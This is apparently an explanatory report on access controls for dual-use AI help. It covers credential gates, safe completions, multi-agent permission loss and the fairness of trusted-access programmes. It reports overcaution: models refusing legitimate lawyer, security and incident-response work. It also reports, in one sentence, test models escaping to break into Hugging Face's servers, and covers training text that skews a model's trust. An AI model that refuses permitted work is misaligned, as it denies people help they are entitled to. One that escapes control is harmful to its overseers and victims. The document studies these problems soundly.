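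Newer tests give mixed results on whether stating a purpose makes a model more likely to help. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested four small open models on legal questions about crime. Llama, Gemma and Apertus refused more often when the user claimed to be a lawyer, and on average more often still when the user claimed to work for a supreme court. Gemma and Apertus refused more often after these polite claims than after an open attempt to override their safety rules. Qwen 3 hardly ever refused, whatever the user claimed. But in the tests by Jones and colleagues, a prompt that set out permission and limits seems to have led most of the agents to go ahead. The effect of a claim apparently depends on the model, the task and how professional the claim sounds. None of these tests included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the results may not apply to the strongest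 current models.

### Wybitul's access controls

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes tying particular kinds of knowledge to particular credentials. The system would work as follows:

1. Experts divide sensitive knowledge into categories by field and risk.
2. For each category, they choose a check that users must pass.
3. As the model writes an answer, the system works out which category the answer belongs to.
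4. If the user hasn't passed the check, the system refuses and explains which one is missing. If it is unsure of the category, it can answer but keep more detailed logs.

In biology, anybody could ask about the basics. Gene-editing protocols would require an identity check, which Wybitul says costs less than $2 per user. A question about which features of a virus's surface are recognised by human antibodies would require a biosafety certificate. Somebody could combine the answer with answers to other harmless-sounding questions to make a virus that escapes the immune system, and refusing such questions by default makes this harder.

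The argument for a check is strongest for requests that a model already refuses, because honest users lose nothing when the company offers one and get an answer if they pass. Requiring a check for answers that users can now get without one would inconvenience honest users. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests. That average is a little misleading, because a virologist might run into the rule all day while most people would never notice it.

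Wybitul's framework was untested when he published it. He offers three ways to classify answers. A company could train a separate model for each level of access, which would be expensive. It could add a filter after the model, but a filter less capable than the model may miss answers it should catch. The most interesting option, still only a proposal, is to store each kind of sensitive knowledge in its own module inside the model, so that a user who avoided activating the module would also lose the knowledge in it.

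Wybitul acknowledges that linking names to requests risks surveillance, that some certificates don't exist everywhere, and that some knowledge may be essential for both harmless and harmful work. Even with better classification, a biosafety certificate would show only that a biologist can handle a pathogen safely, a skill that a dishonest biologist also needs. The framework would improve many decisions, but it wouldn't fully solve the dual-use problem.

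### Whether the model should judge purpose at all

An AI company can let ordinary software decide who gets access, using fixed rules that ignore the wording of a request, however persuasive. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) built such a gate for medical and office records in *Privacy Conductor*. Before the model sees a record, the gate checks the requester's role and, for records about a person, whether the requester has an authorised relationship with that person. A doctor can therefore open the files of assigned patients but not those of a neighbour.

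The gate followed its written policy on all 2,520 combinations of requester and document. This mainly shows that the software worked, since the researchers had written the policy and the labels themselves. When language models wrote the labels, they judged a document's sensitivity correctly 78–86% of the time, but in the worst case gave only 23% of documents the right list of permitted readers. In a separate test on cases from American health privacy law, the most accurate set-up still allowed 11 of 20 illegal disclosures.

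A gate works well for records because the company can withhold them from the model, but the company can't withhold an exploit that the model can write from what it learned in training. Something, usually another model, then has to recognise that a request or an answer concerns an exploit. Fixed rules can still determine who may have the exploit.

In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and train the model itself to check permissions. The system gives the model the user's permissions, and the model must compare them in writing with those the task needs before it answers. Unauthorised requests almost never succeeded in their tests, but the training lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by up to ten percentage points compared with ordinary training. They tested only small models, with at most eight billion parameters. Even here, the model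 doesn't verify anything about the user, because the system supplies the permissions.

That information can get lost when several AI agents work together. One agent might note that a user claims to have permission but nobody has verified it. A second agent summarises the note as "the user has permission", and a third approves the action. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) tested this effect with 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor access to company data. Removing the word "unverified" and the attribution from the note raised approval from 5% to 60% for the model Llama 3.1 8B and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5 14B.

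This can happen without an attack on the system. The models that Hu used to compress notes for storage lost the warning in 36–90% of cases. In a complete chain of agents, the final model approved 57–81% of the risky actions, compared with 5% or less when the warning was intact. But the warning also made the models refuse many safe actions, and one model refused every safe action. Telling models to reject unverified claims didn't work reliably either. Hu recommends storing the verification status in a separate data field attached to the claim, so that an agent can't drop it while rewriting a sentence. Most of the models in the study were small and fairly old, but the advice would be sensible for stronger ones too.

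A model's judgement also depends on what it has read about people. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles that described people using AI for the same tasks but with different motives. The copy that had read about exploitative users saw bad intent in 78% of benign requests, while no other copy did so in more than 2%. The user's history made no difference to how often this distrustful copy saw bad intent in dual-use requests, whereas for the other copies, a suspicious history instead of a helpful one raised the chance by 26–29 percentage points.

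The distrustful copy gave less help with benign requests than the original model did, and more help with malicious ones. The experiment used far more hostile text than a model would normally be trained on, but the model's beliefs about users shifted even when such articles made up 1% of the training text. AI companies publish reports about misuse, which may end up in the training data of later models.

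These results suggest using a model's suspicion to trigger further checks, and leaving the decision to grant access with a system that can verify credentials. A model will often detect something odd in a conversation that fixed rules would miss. But it shouldn't be able to grant permission just because of what a user says, and for moderate harms its suspicion alone is a poor reason to refuse.

### Relying less on purpose

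Since the model often can't tell who is asking, it can choose the reply that would be best across everyone likely to send the same message. Suppose 990 testers and 10 thieves ask for an exploit. A full exploit gives each tester 1 unit of benefit and lets each thief do 200 units of harm. An explanation of the flaw and its repair gives each tester 0.6 units of benefit and lets each thief do 10 units of harm. Half of the testers and 1% of the thieves hold the credential from the earlier example.

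| Who gets the reply | Full exploit | Explanation only | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −1,010 | +494 | 0 |
| Credential holders | +475 | +296 | 0 |
| Everyone else | −1,485 | +198 | 0 |

If the company can check credentials, it should give the exploit to people who hold them and an explanation of the flaw to everyone else. Otherwise, it should give everyone the explanation. The model doesn't have to decide whether any particular person is lying, but somebody still has to estimate what proportion of the people asking are thieves. Thieves can also change that proportion by copying whatever wording gets the best answers.

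Linder and colleagues propose making such estimates without using the stated purpose. They rate a request by how much of an attack the model would carry out, the possible harm, the expertise involved, the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users ask for it. For example, a request for software that starts when a particular Cisco network device boots gets a higher risk rating than one for a script that runs when someone logs in to Windows, because far fewer people have an ordinary reason to need it. The experts who rated requests sometimes disagreed. The framework also applies to one request at a time, so an attacker can still split the work into several.

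The explanation in the table also shows how a model can rely less on purpose by limiting the detail of its answer. OpenAI trains models to do this with a method it calls safe completion. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), training penalises an unsafe answer in proportion to its severity and rewards the model for being helpful, directly or indirectly. The model therefore has to judge whether an answer is safe to give rather than whether the user means well. The researchers found that GPT-5, which had this training, was safer than the earlier o3 on dual-use prompts and much more helpful.

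Leaving out the practical steps may not be enough, though. Uppaal and colleagues found that an automated grader judged 58% of models' high-level answers to dual-use questions unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. Models may have given high-level answers more often when the question was more dangerous, so this doesn't show that vagueness makes an answer worse. But an attacker can still learn from an outline which weak point to look for. When models instead turned the question into a safer one and answered that in concrete detail, the grader judged only 19% of the answers unsafe.

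For the exploit, this could mean showing the user how to check whether a server has the flaw and how to install the patch. That would be enough for many administrators, but not for a tester whose client wants proof that someone can get in. The approach also helps only if the answer is of little use to thieves. With the table's numbers, if the explanation let each thief do more than 30 units of harm instead of 10, the company would do better to refuse everyone without a credential.

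## Who is unfairly shut out?

An AI company that gives exploits only to people with a credential will refuse some honest testers who don't have one. That may be the best policy on average, but it is unfair if the credential is much harder for some honest people to get than for others.

### Two equally honest groups

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people ask for an exploit. Group A's members work for large security firms in rich countries, and group B's are freelancers or work for small firms elsewhere. Each group has 990 honest members and 10 thieves. In group A, 80% of the honest members can get the credential, but in group B only 20% can. One thief in each group also gets it.

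| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest people with the credential | 792 | 198 |
| Honest people the company wrongly refuses | 198 | 792 |
| Thieves with the credential | 1 | 1 |
| Thieves the company refuses | 9 | 9 |
| Share of thieves among people without the credential | 4.3% | 1.1% |

The company applies the same rule to everyone, but it wrongly refuses four times as many people in group B as in group A. The extra 594 refusals make nobody safer, because the rule stops nine thieves in each group.

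Lacking the credential is also weaker evidence of dishonesty in group B, where most honest people lack it. If a thief does 50 times as much harm as an honest user gains, the threshold formula for unlisted uses gives a limit of about 2%. Under that limit, the company should refuse people without the credential in group A and help those in group B. But it couldn't announce this rule, because thieves would claim to belong to group B. The rule would also be unfair to the 198 honest people in group A.

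### Proving innocence

A trusted access programme makes honest people prove that they are not criminals, whereas in a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove guilt. The usual reply is that refusing someone access is not a punishment. States require doctors to qualify before they prescribe, and people don't see this as an accusation against medical students. The programmes also give approved users more than they would otherwise get, since the public safeguards block exploit requests from everyone.

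This reply is convincing while the capability is only a convenience, but it weakens once clients expect testers to use AI, because a tester without access may then lose work to one who has it. The burden should also be proportionate to the possible harm. An identity check that costs a couple of dollars is a small burden for access to exploits, but requiring a professional certificate for every question about passwords would burden thousands of people and prevent very little harm.

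### Country and size

The 80% and 20% in the example are invented. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's programme page lists rejections by country or applicant size, so outsiders can't calculate the real figures. But several of the rules favour large organisations.

Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier at either company. OpenAI says some individuals may have Daybreak Red "as an exception", but they cannot apply for it. An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18 and register two secure ways of signing in, one of them a hardware key. Anyone who loses these and the recovery keys may lose the account permanently. For enterprise customers, OpenAI may verify the organisation instead of checking each person's identity.

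Anthropic tells open-source maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after freely available software, to apply as individuals, who can't get the tier that allows exploit development. This excludes even a maintainer whose code runs on millions of computers, while a testing firm with two certified employees might qualify. Maintainers can still use the public models to look for flaws in their own code, which is probably most of what they need.

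Some barriers are unrelated to an applicant's honesty. In October, organisations using Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, could join only if they already had an exemption from data retention. Bedrock did not yet support the human review of flagged requests that Anthropic normally requires.

Delays also hurt small applicants more. In October Anthropic aimed to answer applicants within seven business days, but decisions on Red Team Access now take more than two weeks. A large firm can give its staff other work while it waits, but a freelancer with a one-week contract will probably lose the job.

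Applicants outside the United States are at a further disadvantage because, after the export controls of June 2026, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations first. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible for its top tier, including some abroad.

An AI company has to obey export law, and some governments might force a local firm to hand over its access. Because that risk comes from the government, an honest researcher in such a country cannot disprove it, however good their references are.

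### OpenAI's credits for defenders

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) is the largest effort to widen access so far. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support, with priority for water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, small banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and others with few security staff. After attacks on American water systems earlier in the year, OpenAI had offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits and other help. Their teams used this support to find and repair flaws without interrupting the water supply.

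The $1 billion OpenAI is offering defenders is credit for its own products (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*), so it probably costs the company less than $1 billion. OpenAI wants defenders to use the credit within about six months, after which a small utility may have to pay or stop using the products. The offer began in the United States, and OpenAI said it intended to include partner countries within weeks.

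Credits also don't replace approval. The application form asks whether an organisation needs access, funding or both, according to The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment*. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that filling in the form guarantees neither. In the example, credits would help the 198 honest people in group B who have the credential but can't afford to use the model much, but they wouldn't help the other 792.

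Part of the programme does address that problem. OpenAI is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which shares threat information with thousands of American public bodies, including schools, hospitals and utilities. The pilot combines Daybreak access with training. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many organisations are in the first group.

Researchers without institutional backing can apply to a much smaller scheme. OpenAI offers them up to $1,000 in credits, but it reviews applications only every three months and may take another four weeks to issue the credits. These cover only publicly available models, so they don't give access to the restricted capabilities.

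### Companies that judge their competitors

A member needs Anthropic's approval for each security product it builds on Claude. Anthropic learns about each product before launch and decides whether it can go ahead, even though the product may compete with Claude, which can review code itself. OpenAI is in a similar position because it sells security tools and chooses which partners may build on its cyber models.

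The companies can reply that somebody has to decide who gets access, and that they know their models best. A firm that Anthropic turns down can also apply to OpenAI, which gives both companies a commercial reason to accept honest customers. Competition helps less when both use the same criterion. For example, neither company lets individuals apply for access to develop exploits. Competition also doesn't reassure a researcher whose earlier work embarrassed the AI company whose approval they now need.

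No published evidence shows that either company has rejected a rival for commercial reasons. But applicants have to trust that neither does so, whereas a judge with a similar financial interest in a case would normally have to withdraw.

### The dispute over Daybreak users' data

Both companies store members' work to look for misuse, which is reasonable. But in autumn 2026, OpenAI tried to use some of that work for another purpose.

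On 30 October, OpenAI emailed members of Daybreak Blue to say that from 29 November it could train its models on their sessions from personal accounts, but not from business or enterprise accounts. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* (2026), sessions from personal accounts had previously been exempt too. Daybreak requires a high-security account mode that turns off training on the user's conversations. The new policy would override that setting for Daybreak sessions only.

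Security researchers objected publicly because their sessions can contain details of unrepaired flaws, often in a client's systems and under a promise of confidentiality. Within hours OpenAI promised a separate way to opt out, though it kept the right to use flagged interactions for safety work. It had not added the option by 4 November, according to AI Founders' *OpenAI's Daybreak Blue U-Turn Shows the Toggle Was Never Your Contract* (2026). OpenAI was also due to end individuals' API access to Daybreak Blue on 20 November, which left anyone who needed it to seek a business account.

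OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that training on these sessions helps strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. This is a serious argument, because a classifier needs examples of honest security work to learn not to block it, and vetted defenders are an excellent source. If the training worked, it could reduce the refusals that security professionals complain about.

But sessions from business accounts would be just as useful for this. The most likely reason for leaving them out is that large customers would have refused. So the people with the least bargaining power would have contributed the most data to safeguards that protect everyone. OpenAI would also have used data for a purpose members had not accepted when they joined, although the programme forbids members to use their access for anything beyond the accepted purpose.

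An opt-out solves most of this for people who hear about it. A fairer version would leave training off unless the member agreed, perhaps in return for credits.

### Refusals without reasons or appeal

In August 2026 a Daybreak Blue user lost access overnight. When he tried to get it back, the website displayed the message "Your identity couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible at this time." These are two different explanations, and he could not tell whether to submit a better passport photo or give up. He described this in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's community forum. In a related thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* (2026), another user reported having the same problem and exchanging more than 20 messages with support.

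Forum complaints come from people with problems, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens, but they do show what a refusal is like for someone without an account manager. OpenAI sends such people to its support staff, and Anthropic lets a rejected organisation reapply after a week. Neither company's programme page mentions an appeal to someone other than the original decision-maker.

The best argument against giving reasons for a refusal is that some of them help thieves write better applications. If a company explains how it recognised a forged reference, the next forgery will be better. But it can tell an applicant that the registration number doesn't match the address without revealing much, and an honest applicant can correct that quickly.

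Anthropic successfully argued in court that the Pentagon had denied it a fair chance to respond. The constitutional rule it relied on binds governments, not private companies, but the reasons for the rule also hold for Anthropic's own applicants.

### How prohibitions can be unfair

Getting rid of permission lists would shift some of the unfairness to other people. Under a list of prohibited harms, a new misuse is allowed until somebody adds it to the list, and people can be harmed in the meantime. For example, the EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent comes 22 months after its first AI bans, although people were already making such images, mostly of women, when the first bans took effect. In the interim, victims could rely on other laws in some cases, but not on the AI Act's list of prohibitions.

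Future victims are also badly placed to object, because people who will lose money to a fraud that nobody has invented yet don't know who they are and can't organise against it. Daybreak's users, who knew they were affected, got a promise from OpenAI within hours.

Vague prohibitions give enforcers a lot of discretion. If a policy bans "misleading" content, a large customer can ask its account manager what that means, while an individual may find out when the company closes their account. AI companies seldom publish how they enforce their policies, so this disparity is hard to measure.

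Automated filters can also block the ordinary work of a whole profession. When Helton, the security practitioner who tested Anthropic's early programme, asked about new settings in Git, a tool programmers use to track changes to code, its filters blocked him. Older models also blocked students in the cyber defence competition.

A more serious case came in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, writes that Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with commercial AI services, but the safeguards blocked them because the evidence was full of attack commands. They used a Chinese model with published weights instead and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. Ondrejka, who works for a company that sells military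 software, acknowledges a commercial interest in looser access rules and concedes that the safeguards exist because the danger is real. Still, the victim of a crime could not get help from the best-known tools, and a two-week application process would have been no use during the emergency.

Prohibitions can be hardest on people who live under bad rules. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) wrote 1,290 test cases with the help of an AI model. In most of them, somebody wants to get around a rule that is unjust, comes from an illegitimate authority or has been applied unfairly, such as a journalist trying to evade censorship in a dictatorship. The models they tested refused 75.4% of such requests, often after discussing what was wrong with the rule. Some caution makes sense, since a model can't check whether the user has described the rule honestly. But a policy of never helping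 people break rules does far more harm in a badly run country than in a well-run one.

### What would help

Publishing criteria is the easiest remedy, and both companies have partly done it. Anthropic lists reasons why it might refuse an organisation, but one of them, the "environment an organization operates in", gives an applicant in Nairobi or Jakarta little idea of whether to apply. Publishing approval rates and waiting times by applicants' country and size would be more useful, because outsiders could then check whether the real figures are close to 80% and 20%.

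Appeals correct mistakes, such as a name that a computer failed to match, but they can't help somebody who fails an unfair test that the company applied correctly. If a freelancer can't get a certificate that the rule requires, a second reviewer will also have to reject them. Appeals therefore work best when the company can also make exceptions. They should be quick, and somebody other than the first reviewer should decide them.

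Several routes to proof would do more for group B, but only if the new routes suit its members. Suppose the company adds a second test that half of the wrongly refused people in each group can pass. Wrongful refusals fall to 99 in group A and 396 in group B, so honest people in group B are still four times as likely to be refused. To get group B down to group A's original 198, the new route would have to work for 594 of the group's 792 wrongly refused members, or 75%. A record of reporting flaws that other people then repaired could work well, because a freelancer can build one in any country without paying for an exam. Each extra route may also let in another thief. If that thief does 50 units of harm and each honest user gains one unit, the benefit to 396 people easily outweighs the harm, but it would not if the knowledge could start an epidemic.

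An independent certifier would remove the conflict of interest that arises when an AI company vets its competitors, and applicants would prove their case once rather than to every company. But a certifier funded by applicants' fees has a reason to approve them, and if every company relies on the same certifier, a single error can shut an honest person out of the whole market. It would be better to have several certifiers and to audit the people they approve. Some could be organisations that already know the applicants. MS-ISAC, for example, could confirm that a small water utility is real far more easily than an AI company could.

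Subsidies could help people pay for proof of their qualifications as well as for using the model. Professional exams for security testers can cost more than $1,000, which is over a month's wages in much of the world. Giving 10,000 people $1,000 each towards exam fees would cost $10 million, or 1% of OpenAI's commitment to defenders. Some applicants would fail and a few thieves would pass, but the money would go to people whose main obstacle is the fee.

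Money can't help applicants who are shut out because of their country. Some of them could hire an approved firm to test their systems and send back only the findings. This would protect a hospital or a bank without giving it the model, but it wouldn't help a local tester who wanted to be hired for the work.
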